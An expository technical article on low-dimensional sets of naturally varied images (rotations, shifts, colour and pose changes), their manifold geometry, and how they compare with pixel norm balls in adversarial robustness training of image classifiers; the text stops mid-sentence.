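# Low-dimensional sets of naturally varied images and what they mean for robustness

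## Images, nuisance parameters and the set of reachable images

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "ship" or "stop sign". A picture can change a good deal while its correct label stays the same, for example when the camera tilts, the object moves towards the edge of the frame, or the light fades. A few numbers are often enough to describe such a change (one angle for the tilt of the camera, for instance), although the picture itself consists of thousands of numbers. As those few numbers vary, the possible pictures of one scene form a very thin set within the space of all possible pictures. Researchers in computer vision have studied such sets since the early 1990s. The sets now also matter to the study of robustness, which is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when its input changes. Most work on robustness has instead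 used the set of all pictures that differ from the original by a small amount of arbitrary pixel noise.

### Pixel space, classifier and loss

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels stores three brightness values (red, green and blue) for each of its 1,024 pixels, or 3,072 numbers in total. These numbers, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. In general, an image with d pixel values is a point in pixel space, R^d. Almost every point in pixel space looks like television static rather than a recognisable picture.

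A classifier gives each point of pixel space one of k labels. If the classifier is a neural network, its behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable weights, w. The loss, ℓ(x, y; w), measures how badly the network does on an image x whose correct label is y. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the average loss small over images and labels drawn from the data distribution.

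### The variation map and the reachable set

A nuisance parameter is a number that changes the image but not its correct label. Let δ be the list of values of all m nuisance parameters, and let Δ, the nuisance space, be the set of values that δ may take.

The running example comes from Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, who turned and shifted the images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. Here δ = (θ, a, b): turn the image by θ degrees about its centre, then move it by a pixels horizontally and b pixels vertically. The content at position (u, v), counted from the centre, moves to

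u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + a

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + b

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to 3 pixels, roughly a tenth of the image width, either way along each axis. Here m = 3 while d = 3,072, and Δ is the box [−30, 30] × [−3, 3] × [−3, 3].

The largest turn, combined with a horizontal shift of 3, moves the point 10 pixels to the right of the centre, (10, 0), to about (11.66, 5). No pixel sits at 11.66, so the program has to blend the values of neighbouring pixels (bilinear interpolation). It also has to fill the corners that the turned image leaves empty, and Engstrom and colleagues used black. These details are part of the mathematics, because the same δ leads to a different point in pixel space if the program fills the corners with a reflection of the image instead.

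The variation map G(x, δ) takes an image x and a list of parameter values δ and returns the varied image, after any blending and filling. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, call such a map a model of natural variation. Their simplest example changes the background colour of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The three parameters are the red, green and blue values of the new background, each between 0 and 255, and the map gives that colour to every pixel whose original value is 12 or less. Here m = 3 again, although the parameters are not geometric.

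Now fix the image x and let δ run over all of Δ. The images that come out form the reachable set:

B(x) = { G(x, δ) : δ ∈ Δ }

In the running example, B(x) contains every turned and shifted version of one photograph, including the original (θ = a = b = 0). Whole-degree turns combined with whole-pixel shifts give 61 × 7 × 7 = 2,989 parameter settings, and Δ also contains all the values in between. This implicit definition gives a way to make a member from each δ, but no direct test of whether some other image belongs. Testing this requires searching for a δ that reproduces the image.

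Robey and colleagues call B(x) a learned image manifold and state that it has the same dimension as Δ. A manifold is a set that looks like ordinary m-dimensional space near each of its points, as the surface of a globe looks flat from close by. Their statement requires some conditions on G, which come next. For now, B(x) is just the set of images obtained by varying m numbers.

### The norm ball as a special case

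An adversarial example is an input that looks to a person like the original x but that the classifier labels differently. "Looks like" is very hard to define because a definition would have to capture human perception. Engstrom and colleagues recount that most earlier work therefore used distance instead, counting an image as similar to x if it lies within a small distance ε of x. These images form a norm ball around x.

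The shape of the ball depends on how one measures distance. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), uses an L∞ ball of radius 8/255 in some of its CIFAR-10 experiments. Each of an image's 3,072 values can then go up or down by as much as 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, independently of the others.

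Images that are close enough in norm look alike, but images that look alike can be far apart in norm. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a slight rotation, which hardly changes how the image looks to a person but moves edges all over it, so the pixel changes add up to a large distance.

In the notation of the variation map, a norm ball is what one gets by choosing

G(x, δ) = x + δ, with Δ = { δ ∈ R^d : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

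The reachable set is then exactly the ball, as Robey and colleagues point out. But m now equals d, so the parameter list δ is as long as an image (3,072 numbers in the running example), and each nuisance parameter is just the change in one pixel value.

A rotated photograph can also be written as x plus a difference, but that difference depends on the photograph. Adding the difference that rotates a photograph of a ship by 10 degrees to a photograph of a frog would only smear the frog. A fixed collection of additive changes therefore cannot replace the general map G(x, δ).

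### Training against the worst parameter value

If a classifier is to withstand every allowed change, training has to take account of the changes that hurt it most. Robey and colleagues write the task as a min-max problem:

min over w of E[ max over δ ∈ Δ of ℓ(G(x, δ), y; w) ]

where E is the average over images x and labels y from the data distribution. The problem has two levels. On the inner one the weights stand still. For each image separately, the task is to find the parameter values δ* that make the loss as large as possible, or, what comes to the same thing, the point of B(x) on which the network does worst. On the outer level the images G(x, δ*) stand still, and the task is to change the weights so that the average loss on them falls. Once the weights have changed, a different δ may be the worst one, so training has to go back and forth between the two.

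Because the maximum is inside the average, each image has its own worst case, so the hardest angle for a ship may not be the hardest for a frog. The maximum also makes this problem different from the more familiar practice of training on randomly varied copies, which lowers the loss at a typical δ. Suppose the loss on one photograph is 0.1 when it is upright, 0.3 after a turn of 20 degrees and 4.6 after a turn of 25 degrees the other way. The mean is about 1.7, but the inner maximum is 4.6, and the two smaller losses don't affect it.

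If Δ contains only the value that changes nothing, the maximum disappears and the formula reduces to ordinary training. If G(x, δ) = x + δ and Δ is a norm ball, the formula becomes the problem behind adversarial training, the standard defence against small pixel perturbations. For neural networks, practical algorithms approximate both the inner maximization and the outer minimization, because we can't expect to solve either exactly.

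The corresponding measure for a trained classifier is worst-case accuracy, the share of test images that it labels correctly at every δ in Δ. For example, a classifier that mislabels each test image at one in every hundred allowed angles is right 99 per cent of the time on randomly rotated images, but its worst-case accuracy is zero. Worst-case accuracy is hard to measure because a search through Δ can miss failures, so an incomplete search gives only an upper bound.

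### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a reachable set is much older than its use in robust training. In *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance* (1992), Simard, Le Cun and Denker looked for a better way to compare handwritten digits than pixel-by-pixel Euclidean distance. They showed a 9 that was closer, by Euclidean distance, to a stored 4 than to a stored 9 with a different slant and line thickness. They therefore considered the set of all transformed versions of a pattern. They described this set as a manifold of at most n dimensions when the transformation has n parameters. Even a plain shift traces a highly non-linear path through pixel space. For example, as a "3" slides upwards, the pixel at the top middle changes from black to white three times. Because the distance between two curved sets is hard to compute, they approximated each set with a flat one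 around the original pattern and measured the distance between those. On digits from US mail envelopes, choosing the nearest stored example by this distance gave an error rate of 2.6 per cent, against 5.9 per cent for Euclidean distance.

Computer vision researchers came to similar sets while working on how to recognize solid objects. In *Parametric eigenspace representation for visual learning and recognition*, Murase and Nayar (1993) compressed a large set of views of an object into a low-dimensional space, where the views formed a surface. The surface a new image fell on identified the object, and the image's position on that surface gave the object's pose. In *Visual Learning and Recognition of 3-D Objects from Appearance*, Murase and Nayar (1995) treated recognition as matching appearance, which depends on pose and lighting as well as shape.

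The names for these sets of images come from signal processing. Donoho and Grimes, in *Image manifolds which are isometric to Euclidean space*, studied "articulation manifolds", families of images produced by changing the positions of objects in a scene. Their example was a black disk on a white background. Wakin, Donoho and colleagues (2005), in *The Multiscale Structure of Non-Differentiable Image Manifolds*, used the term "image appearance manifolds" and let the parameter represent location, orientation or the arrangement of an object's moving parts, with camera position and lighting as possible additions. Nagaraj, Sankaranarayanan and Baraniuk (2011), in *A Theory for Optical flow-based Transport on Image Manifolds*, split image formation into two steps, in which the parameter acts on the three-dimensional scene and the camera then takes the picture.

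An articulation manifold differs from the reachable set in that it is defined from a known scene, so the image of a mug turned by 90 degrees is determined. The map G(x, δ) takes only a picture as its starting point, and a picture of a mug doesn't show its far side. Rotations and shifts within the image plane require little information beyond the picture, except to fill in the corners. For rotations out of the plane or changes in weather, G has to add content from another source, and Robey and colleagues fit such maps to data.

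Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, introduced the set to the study of classifier robustness. They took all geometrically transformed versions of one image and measured the shortest path within that set from the original to an image on which the classifier changes its answer. A longer average path means a more invariant classifier. Two years later, Engstrom and colleagues formulated the inner maximisation over θ, a and b and trained networks on an approximation to it. Both the set and the worst-case search over a few parameters therefore predate the work of Robey and colleagues in 2020. Their formulation is more general, since G may be any map, including one fitted to data. They also explicitly contrasted the geometry of a small ball around x with that of a set that has the dimension of Δ and can reach far from x. Robey repeats the contrast in his thesis, where he describes the reachable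 set as "submanifolds" around x in pixel space.

### Whether the label survives

All of this assumes that every image in B(x) has the same correct label as x. The min-max problem includes no check of this assumption, which depends on Δ and G. The formula pairs G(x, δ) with the original label y whatever the varied image shows.

Simard and colleagues had already given the standard counterexample, a 6 that rotation turns into a 9. Robey and colleagues give the full circle, from 0 to 360 degrees, as the nuisance space of their rotation map. If that space were used for handwritten digits, half a turn would make a 6 look like a 9, but its training label would still be 6. A good classifier would call it a 9 and so have a high loss on it. The inner problem would therefore tend to select this image, and the outer problem would then push the weights towards calling it a 6. The real 9s in the training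 data would have the opposite effect. If the reachable sets of a 6 and a 9 share an image, no classifier can be right on every image in both sets. Limiting rotations to 30 degrees avoids this conflict. Simard and colleagues instead used a distance that is insensitive to small rotations but not to large ones.

The right Δ therefore depends on the task. For satellite photographs taken from straight above, the full circle of rotations may be suitable. The same problem can arise with background colour. The background map for MNIST allows pure white, which leaves little of a white digit visible except the grey rim of its strokes.

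Norm balls need the same assumption, as Robey remarks in his thesis. The perturbed image x + δ must keep the label of x for every δ in the ball. This assumption also fails when the radius ε is so large that the ball around an image of one digit contains images of other digits.

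## When a few parameters trace out a manifold

Robey and colleagues state that B(x) is a manifold with as many dimensions as Δ. This requires conditions on G, and many ordinary image changes violate at least one of them. Most violations are mild, in that the set may have corners or fewer dimensions than there are parameters, but it stays thin. Sharp edges in the image are more serious, because with an ideally sharp edge the set has no tangent anywhere.

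### Four sufficient conditions

For a fixed image x, G(x, δ) maps m parameters to d pixel values. Its derivative with respect to δ is the Jacobian J, a matrix with d rows and m columns. Column j holds the rate at which each pixel value changes as the jth parameter increases with the others fixed. Each column has one entry per pixel value, so it can be viewed as an image. For a horizontal shift, the entries are zero where the photograph is uniform, and large in magnitude along vertical edges.

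By a standard theorem of differential geometry, B(x) is a smooth m-dimensional manifold if

- Δ is compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its own edge;
- G has continuous derivatives in δ;
- J has rank m at every δ, so that no column is a combination of the others;
- no two values of δ give the same image.

Continuous derivatives rule out corners. They also prevent a single parameter from filling two dimensions. This can happen when a map is only continuous, because some continuous curves pass through every point of a square.

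The rank condition rules out both spikes and collapse, where changing a parameter does nothing. The plane curve (t², t³) has a smooth formula and never repeats a point, but it has a spike at t = 0 because both derivatives are zero there, which lets the curve reverse direction.

If two parameter values can give the same image, the set can cross itself like a figure eight, and near the crossing it looks like an X instead of a line.

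Compactness is the least obvious requirement. Suppose a clock has two soft-edged hands of different lengths that turn at speeds whose ratio is irrational. Time is the only parameter of its pictures, and no two times give the same picture. But if time is unbounded, the pictures come arbitrarily close to every combination of hand positions, so infinitely many strands of the curve pass near any one picture. Limiting time to a single day makes the parameter set compact, and the pictures then form an ordinary curve.

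In the running example of turned and shifted photographs, Δ is a box that includes its faces, so it is compact. Whether G has continuous derivatives depends on how the program blends pixels. With bilinear interpolation, each pixel value changes at a constant rate as the photograph slides from one whole-pixel position to the next, so the image moves along a straight line in pixel space. The rates jump at each whole-pixel position, so the horizontal shifts form a chain of straight pieces with corners between them. Cubic interpolation rounds off the corners because its blending weights have continuous slopes. A program that copies the nearest pixel can produce only finitely many images, so its B(x) is a set of isolated points.

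The box also has an edge, and so does B(x). The set stops at the largest allowed turn, 30 degrees, and near that point it looks like half a line. Mathematicians call this a manifold with boundary, or with corners in the case of a box. A full circle of rotations has no edge. Rotating by 0 or 360 degrees gives the same picture, which formally breaks the last condition, but joining the two ends of the interval into a circle fixes this.

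The rotations of a solid object in space form a three-dimensional set without an edge, written SO(3). The pictures of one object in all these poses form its pose manifold. Liang, Turaga and Srivastava (2023), in *Learning Pose Image Manifolds Using Geometry-Preserving GANs and Elasticae*, rightly describe it as "at most" three-dimensional if the projection onto the image is smooth and the object has no rotational symmetry. Beaudett, Liang and Srivastava (2025), in *Investigating Image Manifolds of 3D Objects*, go further and say it has the same topology as SO(3) under such assumptions, but they leave the precise conditions to a later paper.

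### Symmetry, clipping and occlusion

Rotating a uniformly coloured disc about its centre doesn't change the image, so even if Δ is a whole circle of angles, B(x) is a single point and the only column of J is zero. Nagaraj and colleagues give a three-dimensional example, a uniformly coloured sphere, and exclude such cases by assuming that the set of images has the same topology as the parameter space.

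A square rotated about its centre looks the same every 90 degrees, so a full turn traces the same loop of images four times. The images still form an ordinary loop even though one of the four conditions fails, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The failure does mean that an image no longer determines the angle, since each image matches four angles. This hardly matters for robustness, because a classifier that is right about every image on the loop is right at all four angles.

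Clipping pixel values creates corners in the path that the images trace out. Suppose the only parameter is b, an amount added to every pixel value, with values capped at 255. At first all 3,072 values rise together and the image moves in a straight line. A value that started at 200 reaches the cap at b = 55 and stops changing, which bends the path. By the time half the values have reached the cap, the path has turned 45 degrees from its initial direction. At b = 255 the image is entirely white and the path ends, even if Δ contains larger values of b.

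Occlusion also creates corners in the manifold, and Wakin and colleagues worked out two cases. In the simpler one, a white square slides sideways out of the frame. While the whole square is in view, its left and right edges both move. Once the leading edge passes the border, only the trailing edge still moves in the image. The two edges contribute equal and perpendicular parts to the change in the image, so losing one abruptly turns the direction of change by 45 degrees.

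The other case is a cube seen face-on, with its front in a different shade from its sides. Tilting it forward and back brings opposite sides into view, so the two movements don't change the image in opposite directions as they would on a smooth surface. The same is true of turning it left and right, and only rolling it in the image plane is smooth. Wakin and colleagues sampled small random rotations around this view and found that the images spread mainly in five directions, although a rotation has three parameters. The images spread in four directions around views that show exactly two faces, and in the expected three around views that show three faces. The set of images therefore has corners only at special viewpoints, and blurring the pictures does not remove them.

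### The weaker statement that survives

Corners, repeats and collapses all leave one useful property in place. The map G is Lipschitz in δ if there is a constant L such that

‖G(x, δ) − G(x, δ′)‖ ≤ L ‖δ − δ′‖

for all δ and δ′ in Δ. In words, a small change of the parameters can move the image only a proportionately small distance. Bilinear interpolation and clipping both keep to such a limit. So does a neural network made of linear layers and rectified linear units (which replace negative numbers by zero), as long as Δ is bounded. Such a network usually has kinks, so the full manifold theorem does not apply to it, and this matters for maps G that people fit to data.

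The Lipschitz property bounds the covering number of B(x), the smallest number of balls of radius r that cover the set. If we cut Δ into cubes of side η, the number of cubes grows like η^−m as η shrinks. Two points in the same cube are at most √m·η apart, so their images are at most L√m·η apart, and one ball of radius r = L√m·η covers the images from the whole cube. The covering number therefore grows no faster than r^−m as r shrinks. The exponent of this growth is one of the standard definitions of dimension, so B(x) has dimension at most m.

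The same count also bounds the volume of B(x). Each ball in pixel space has volume proportional to r^d, so the total volume of the cover is at most a constant times r^(d−m). If m is smaller than d, this bound goes to zero as r does, so B(x) has zero volume. In the running example, halving r requires up to 8 times as many balls, but the volume of each ball falls by a factor of 2^3072.

The manifold conditions are stronger than necessary for claims about how little of pixel space the set takes up. They matter for arguments that use derivatives, such as following a gradient through Δ or replacing the set with its tangent space.

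### Tangent vectors and the matrix JᵀJ

Where G is smooth, a small change h in the parameters moves the image by approximately Jh, a weighted sum of the columns of J. These columns are called tangent vectors, and the set of all their weighted sums is the tangent space, the flat m-dimensional space that best fits the manifold at that point. Simard and colleagues used such a space to approximate a set of transformed digits. Without a formula for G, one can estimate the tangent space from neighbouring pictures. Liang and colleagues subtract two images of an object in nearly the same pose, divide by the angle between the poses, and extract the main directions from several such differences.

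The squared distance that the image moves is approximately

‖Jh‖² = hᵀ (JᵀJ) h

The matrix JᵀJ is m × m, however large the image. Its jth diagonal entry is the square of the distance the image moves per unit change in parameter j, to first order. An off-diagonal entry is large when two parameters change the image in similar ways. If some combination of parameter changes leaves the image the same to first order, JᵀJ has a zero eigenvalue and J has rank less than m.

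A picture of one soft round spot shows this in numbers. Let the spot have brightness exp(−q²/2s²) at distance q from its own centre, and place it ρ pixels to the right of the image centre. With the parameters in the order (θ, a, b) and the angle θ in radians, the matrix before any turn or shift is, up to small effects of pixel sampling,

JᵀJ = (π/2) × [ ρ² 0 ρ ; 0 1 0 ; ρ 0 1 ]

with semicolons between the rows. For ρ = 10, a shift of one pixel moves the image by 1.25 and a turn of one degree by about 0.22. So a degree counts for roughly a sixth of a pixel here, which is worth knowing before one lays a grid over Δ.

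The matrix also has determinant zero. No column of J is zero, so each of the three parameters changes the picture, but turning the image by a small angle and then shifting it back by ρ times that angle leaves the round spot where it was. B(x) is therefore two-dimensional although m = 3. Adding a second spot elsewhere in the picture restores the missing dimension. Photographs nearly always contain enough detail to avoid an exact loss of rank, though one eigenvalue can still be much smaller than the others.

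### Curvature as the turning of the tangent space

A flat approximation is only good for as long as the tangent space keeps roughly the same direction. For the soft spot, sliding it by t pixels turns the tangent vector for that shift by an angle whose cosine is

(1 − t²/2s²) exp(−t²/4s²)

This reaches zero at t = √2·s. For a spot with s = 2 pixels, the tangent vector turns by a right angle after a shift of only 2.8 pixels, which is less than Engstrom and colleagues allow. The vector turns faster for smaller spots. Wakin and colleagues measured the same dependence for a blurred disc, where the tangent space turned by a nearly constant angle whenever the shift was a fixed multiple of the blur's width.

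Such a path bends so much that an image can travel far along it and stay close to its starting point. As the spot with s = 2 slides by 10 pixels, the image travels 12.5 units along the path but ends up only 5.0 units from its starting point in a straight line. Further shifting adds almost nothing to the straight-line distance, because the old and new spots no longer overlap. For a sharp disc, as Nagaraj and colleagues point out, this distance stops growing once the disc has moved by more than its own diameter. Euclidean distance between two pictures is therefore a poor guide to the distance between their parameters, unless the pictures are close.

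Curvature has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. Rolling a sheet of paper into a tube bends it in space but doesn't change lengths measured along the paper. The set of shifted spots is similar because JᵀJ for the two shifts is the same at every position, so lengths measured within the set agree, up to a constant factor, with distances in the parameter plane. Donoho and Grimes prove this for any smooth image with circular symmetry. The set is flat when measured from within but bends strongly in pixel space, and that bending affects a classifier that divides pixel space with a flat boundary.

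### An ideal edge has no tangent

So far the pictures have been soft. Now take an image on a continuous plane, without pixels, that is black to the left of an upright edge of length ℓ and white to the right, with brightness 0 and 1. Shift the edge by t. The brightness changes by 1 on a strip of width t and height ℓ, and nowhere else. The squared L2 distance is the integral of the squared change, which is the area of the strip, so

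‖I_t − I_0‖ = √(ℓt)

A tangent vector would be the limit of (I_t − I_0)/t as t goes to zero. The length of that quotient is √(ℓ/t). With ℓ = 1, it is 10 at t = 0.01 and 100 at t = 0.0001. It grows without limit as t shrinks, so the curve has no tangent anywhere.

A second shift by t changes a strip next to the one changed by the first shift. The strips don't overlap, so the two changes are perpendicular in the space of images. The path therefore turns through a right angle at every step, however small the steps are. After n steps it is only √n step lengths from the start, which explains the square root.

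The curve has infinite length. Dividing a shift of 1 into n equal parts gives n pieces of length √(ℓ/n), for a total of √(nℓ), which grows without limit as n increases. Donoho and Grimes did the calculation for a black disc on white, where the area that changes is also proportional to the shift. They state the general result that the translations of any image with edges form a continuous but non-differentiable manifold, in which paths have infinite length. In the loose sense, the set still looks like ordinary m-dimensional space near each point, if we allow unlimited crumpling. Wakin and colleagues add that relabelling the parameters can't make the manifold differentiable, and they extend the conclusion to every parameter that moves edges, including most changes of pose.

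The covering number, which is the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the curve, measures how crumpled the curve is. A ball centred on the curve contains only the shifts within r²/ℓ of its centre, so covering a total shift of 1 takes about ℓ/(2r²) such balls. Allowing other centres could at most about halve this number, because shifts more than 4r²/ℓ apart give images more than 2r apart, which no single ball can contain. With ℓ = 1, a radius of 0.1 takes between 25 and 50 balls, and a radius of 0.01 takes between 2,500 and 5,000. Making the radius ten times smaller multiplies the number of balls by a hundred, compared with ten for a smooth curve. Measured by covering, the curve therefore has dimension 2, although it has a single parameter.

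The Lipschitz argument still works, but with a different exponent. If distances between images grow at most as the square root of distances between parameters, the number of balls of radius r needed to cover a set with m parameters grows no faster than r^−2m, so the dimension is at most 2m. A disc that can move in two directions reaches this limit and needs about r^−4 balls. Even with ideal edges, a three-parameter set has dimension at most six.

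### How blur and pixels restore smoothness

Real cameras blur edges. Suppose the lens applies a Gaussian blur of width s. The tangent vector for a shift now exists, and viewed as an image it is a soft ridge along the edge. Its squared length is ℓ/(2√π·s), so the image moves at a finite rate per unit of shift. That rate grows as 1/√s, so cutting the blur width to a quarter doubles it. Donoho and Grimes find the same growth for shapes with smooth curved outlines.

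Distance grows in proportion to t, as on a smooth curve, when the shift is much smaller than the blur, and in proportion to √t when the shift is much larger. The two formulas give equal distances at a shift of about 3.5s. The number of covering balls grows like 1/r when r is well below √(ℓs) and like 1/r² when r is well above it, so the dimension of such a set depends on the radius at which it is measured.

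Pixels have a similar effect because each one averages the light that falls on it. As an upright edge crosses one column of a 32 by 32 greyscale image, the 32 values in that column change together at a constant rate, so the image moves along a straight line of length √32, or about 5.7. When the edge enters the next column, different values begin to change, and the path turns by 90 degrees. Over a shift of six pixels, the image travels 33.9 units and ends 13.9 units from where it began. Averaging over pixels makes the map Lipschitz and the length finite, but it leaves a right-angled corner at every pixel boundary. Removing these corners also requires some blur. *A geometric approach to multi-view compressive imaging* describes the same dependence for pictures of a teapot from different camera positions, where smoothing the images more makes the manifold smoother.

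Wakin and colleagues measured how the best-fitting flat space behaves above the pixel scale. They took a disc with two shift parameters, sampled images within a small range of positions, and fitted a plane to them. Halving the range from 1/4 to 1/8 turned the plane by about 30 degrees. On a smooth surface the planes would settle down as the range shrinks. For a blurred disc they derived the turning exactly in the limit of weak blur. If the width of the blur falls from s to αs, the tangent planes differ by an angle whose cosine is

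√( 2α / (α² + 1) )

Each halving of the blur turns the tangent plane by 26.6 degrees, however small the blur already is. A sixteenfold reduction turns it by about 69 degrees, so the tangent plane of a heavily blurred picture is nearly useless for the sharp one. In a digital image the turning must stop at some scale, but according to Wakin and colleagues it continues down to the finest one.

Their remedy is to change the scale during the search for the parameters behind a given image. One starts with a rough guess, heavily blurs both the given image and the image generated from the guess, and projects the difference between them onto the tangent vectors of the blurred set to get a correction. Then one repeats this with less blur. On 256 by 256 images of a disc, the initial errors in position were 0.15 and 0.19, with a pixel width of 0.0039. After four rounds they were below a millionth. With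 strong noise added to the image, the errors stayed near a thousandth, still less than a pixel. The same procedure recovered all six position and rotation parameters of an icosahedron from a noisy picture, though the blur had to be reduced more gradually.

Nagaraj and colleagues object that blurring removes fine detail, and that tangents defined through a sequence of blurs are impractical when one has only samples from the set. They describe the change from one image to another by optical flow, a field of arrows giving each point's displacement. When an edge shifts, the arrows grow in proportion to the shift rather than to its square root. This approach requires a flow to exist, and occlusion can leave some arrows undefined. In *BrownNe*, Nagaraj and Hickok (2024) keep the pixel distances but replace the derivative. They average the difference quotient over a range of finite steps, which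 gives a usable direction even where no derivative exists, and apply this method to the same problem of finding an image's parameters.

Donoho and Grimes took a different approach, comparing path lengths rather than computing them. As the blur vanishes, all path lengths go to infinity at the same rate, so the ratio of any two approaches a finite value. In place of JᵀJ they get an integral along the outline of the shape, which depends only on how fast each piece of the outline moves at right angles to itself. For a shifted disc the resulting matrix is constant, so the set is flat in the same sense as the rolled paper. For a rectangle of variable width and height, the matrix changes with the shape, because widening a tall rectangle moves longer edges than widening a short one, and the distance per unit of width therefore depends on the height. The set of rectangles is intrinsically curved,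 and they expect the same of many changes of viewpoint in three dimensions.

### Measured shapes of pose manifolds

The sets for discs and rectangles are simple enough to calculate, but Beaudett and colleagues measured the sets for more complicated shapes. They rendered pictures of 13 computer models, including cars, aeroplanes, animals and a sofa, and of 11 prisms with between 3 and 1,000 sides. In the simplest experiment, they leaned each object forward by 45 degrees and turned it once about its own axis in 500 steps. They then used multidimensional scaling, which places points in a low-dimensional space so that the distances between them match the distances between the images as closely as possible. They chose eight dimensions for these loops of images.

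These loops have one parameter, as a circle does, but they don't fit into a plane. The three main directions generally captured only about 50 to 75 per cent of their variation. The loops bend through many more dimensions than they have parameters, as one would expect if the tangent vector keeps turning in new directions. Linear methods that treat a pose manifold as flat will therefore miss much of it.

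The paths reflected the objects' symmetry. The car looks nearly the same from above after half a turn, and its path went round almost the same loop twice. The wings and fuselage of one aeroplane form a rough cross, and its path made four similar loops, while the chair's made only one. For prisms with four to ten sides, the path repeated its loop once for each side. As the number of sides grew, the pictures in different poses became more alike and the loops shrank. At 100 sides and more, little but noise remained, so the prisms gradually approach the single point of the rotated disc.

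Beaudett and colleagues also compared the shapes of the loops after removing differences in position, size and orientation in the eight-dimensional space. The cars' loops were close in shape to one another, the aeroplanes' loops were mostly close to those of other aeroplanes, and the dog's loop was close to the zebra's. The sofa's loop was close to those of the cars, and the sofa shares the cars' rectangular outline from above. When the researchers expanded the set of poses to 8,010 rotations spread over all of SO(3), the sofa no longer grouped with the cars, but the other groups remained. Similar groups appeared when the objects stayed still and a lamp circled them.

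The distances behind these groups are less reliable than the groups themselves. When Beaudett and colleagues reran the scaling method on the same pictures of the same car, with different random starting points or the pictures in a different order, the results typically differed by about 0.5 on their measure of shape. Distances between similar objects were often around 0.5 too, and those between less similar objects were typically 0.8, so a single distance between two objects means little. They reduced the problem by fixing the random start and aligning the objects by hand. The same groups also recur with different sets of poses and with lighting, which supports the grouping.

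They call the manifolds smooth as well as nonlinear. The distances between the images are good evidence of nonlinearity, but the evidence for smoothness is much weaker, because before drawing the curves they replaced each point on a loop with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, and repeated this ten times.

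## The reachable set compared with a norm ball

The min-max problem has the same form for a norm ball and for B(x), but the two sets have little in common. A classifier can be right on every image in one and still fail on the other.

The table compares the sets for one 32 by 32 colour photograph. From here on, pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), so the usual L∞ radius of 8/255 is about 0.031. The reachable set contains all rotations of the photograph by up to 30 degrees and all shifts of up to 3 pixels along each axis.

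| | L∞ ball of radius 8/255 | Turned and shifted versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dimension | 3,072 | at most 3 |
| Share of the volume of all images | about 10^−3694 | 0 |
| L2 distance reached from x | 1.74 | 4.9 or more, if the picture has one strong full-height edge |
| Convex | yes | no |
| Balls of radius 4/255 needed to cover it | 2^3072, or about 10^925 | at most about 250 million |

The L∞ ball is a cube with sides of length 16/255, so its share of the volume of image space is (16/255)^3072. The share is smaller if some pixels are close to black or white, because part of the ball then lies outside the valid range. The reachable set has zero volume, as the covering argument showed. A random picture has practically no chance of landing in either set, so this difference does not matter much.

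Distance is more informative about what the sets contain. The closest points on the surface of the ball are 0.031 from x in L2, and are reached by changing a single pixel value by 8/255. The farthest points are the corners of the cube, where every value changes by that amount, and they are √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 from x. An all-black image and an all-white one are 55.4 apart. The whole ball is therefore close to x, while B(x) can quickly extend beyond that neighbourhood.

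A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. The norm ball is convex, so halving a permitted change always gives another permitted change. The reachable set B(x) is not convex, because averaging a photograph shifted 3 pixels left with the same photograph shifted 3 pixels right gives a double exposure, which no single shift can produce. Convexity also makes it easy to return to the L∞ ball when a search leaves it, by limiting every pixel change to 8/255. Returning from an arbitrary image to B(x) requires a search for the parameters of the nearest image in the set.

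### A shifted edge

An image might be dark grey (0.25) to the left of a vertical edge and light grey (0.75) to the right, in all three colour channels. Shifting the edge by one pixel changes one column of 32 pixels, or 96 values, by 0.5 each. This moves the image 0.5 × √96 ≈ 4.9 in L2, almost three times the distance from the ball's centre to its corners. Each change of 0.5 is also about 16 times what the ball allows for any one value.

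The shifted picture is therefore in B(x) but not in the ball. Brightening one pixel in the middle of the dark area by 0.03 gives an image in the ball that no turn or shift of the picture produces, so neither set contains the other.

With bilinear interpolation, a shift of t pixels (for t up to 1) changes each pixel in the column by 0.5t, so the picture leaves the ball after a shift of about a sixteenth of a pixel. If the edge runs through the centre of the picture, a turn of about a quarter of a degree also takes the picture out of the ball, because the ends of the edge move the most. Another common benchmark uses an L2 ball of radius 0.5, which this picture leaves after a shift of a tenth of a pixel.

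Enlarging the L∞ ball to contain the shifted picture would require a radius of 0.5. Every image with values between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of uniform mid-grey, so the balls around a ship and a frog would both contain that grey image, and no classifier could label it correctly for both. The reachable set can include distant images without this problem because it contains so few of the images at that distance.

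### How large each search is

An L∞ ball is a cube, and a ball of half its radius is a cube with half the side. Each small cube has 2^−3072 of the large cube's volume, so covering the large cube takes at least 2^3072 small ones, and a grid of that many is enough. For balls in other norms, the same volume argument gives 2^3072 as a lower bound.

The corresponding number for B(x) depends on the photograph. Suppose neighbouring pixels, including those in the black surround, never differ by more than 0.5. If the content at some point moves by s pixels (horizontal plus vertical movement), bilinear interpolation changes the value there by at most s/2. To keep every reachable image within 4/255 of some grid image, the content may be at most 0.031 pixels out of place anywhere. Dividing this allowance equally between the turn and the two shifts takes 1,653 angles and 392 positions along each axis,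 or 254 million settings, which is few enough for a computer to go through.

A practical search uses far fewer settings. For example, 31 angles two degrees apart and 5 positions along each axis, 1.5 pixels apart, make 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 settings. This coarse grid can miss failures because the true shift can be 0.75 pixels from the nearest grid position. For the picture with the single edge, such a shift can move the image by 3.7, about twice the reach of the entire norm ball.

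### Why a gradient searches the ball well

If an attacker had to visit 10^925 places to find the worst image in the ball, norm-ball attacks would be hopeless. In fact they often succeed within a few steps, because the loss of a typical network is close to linear over short distances:

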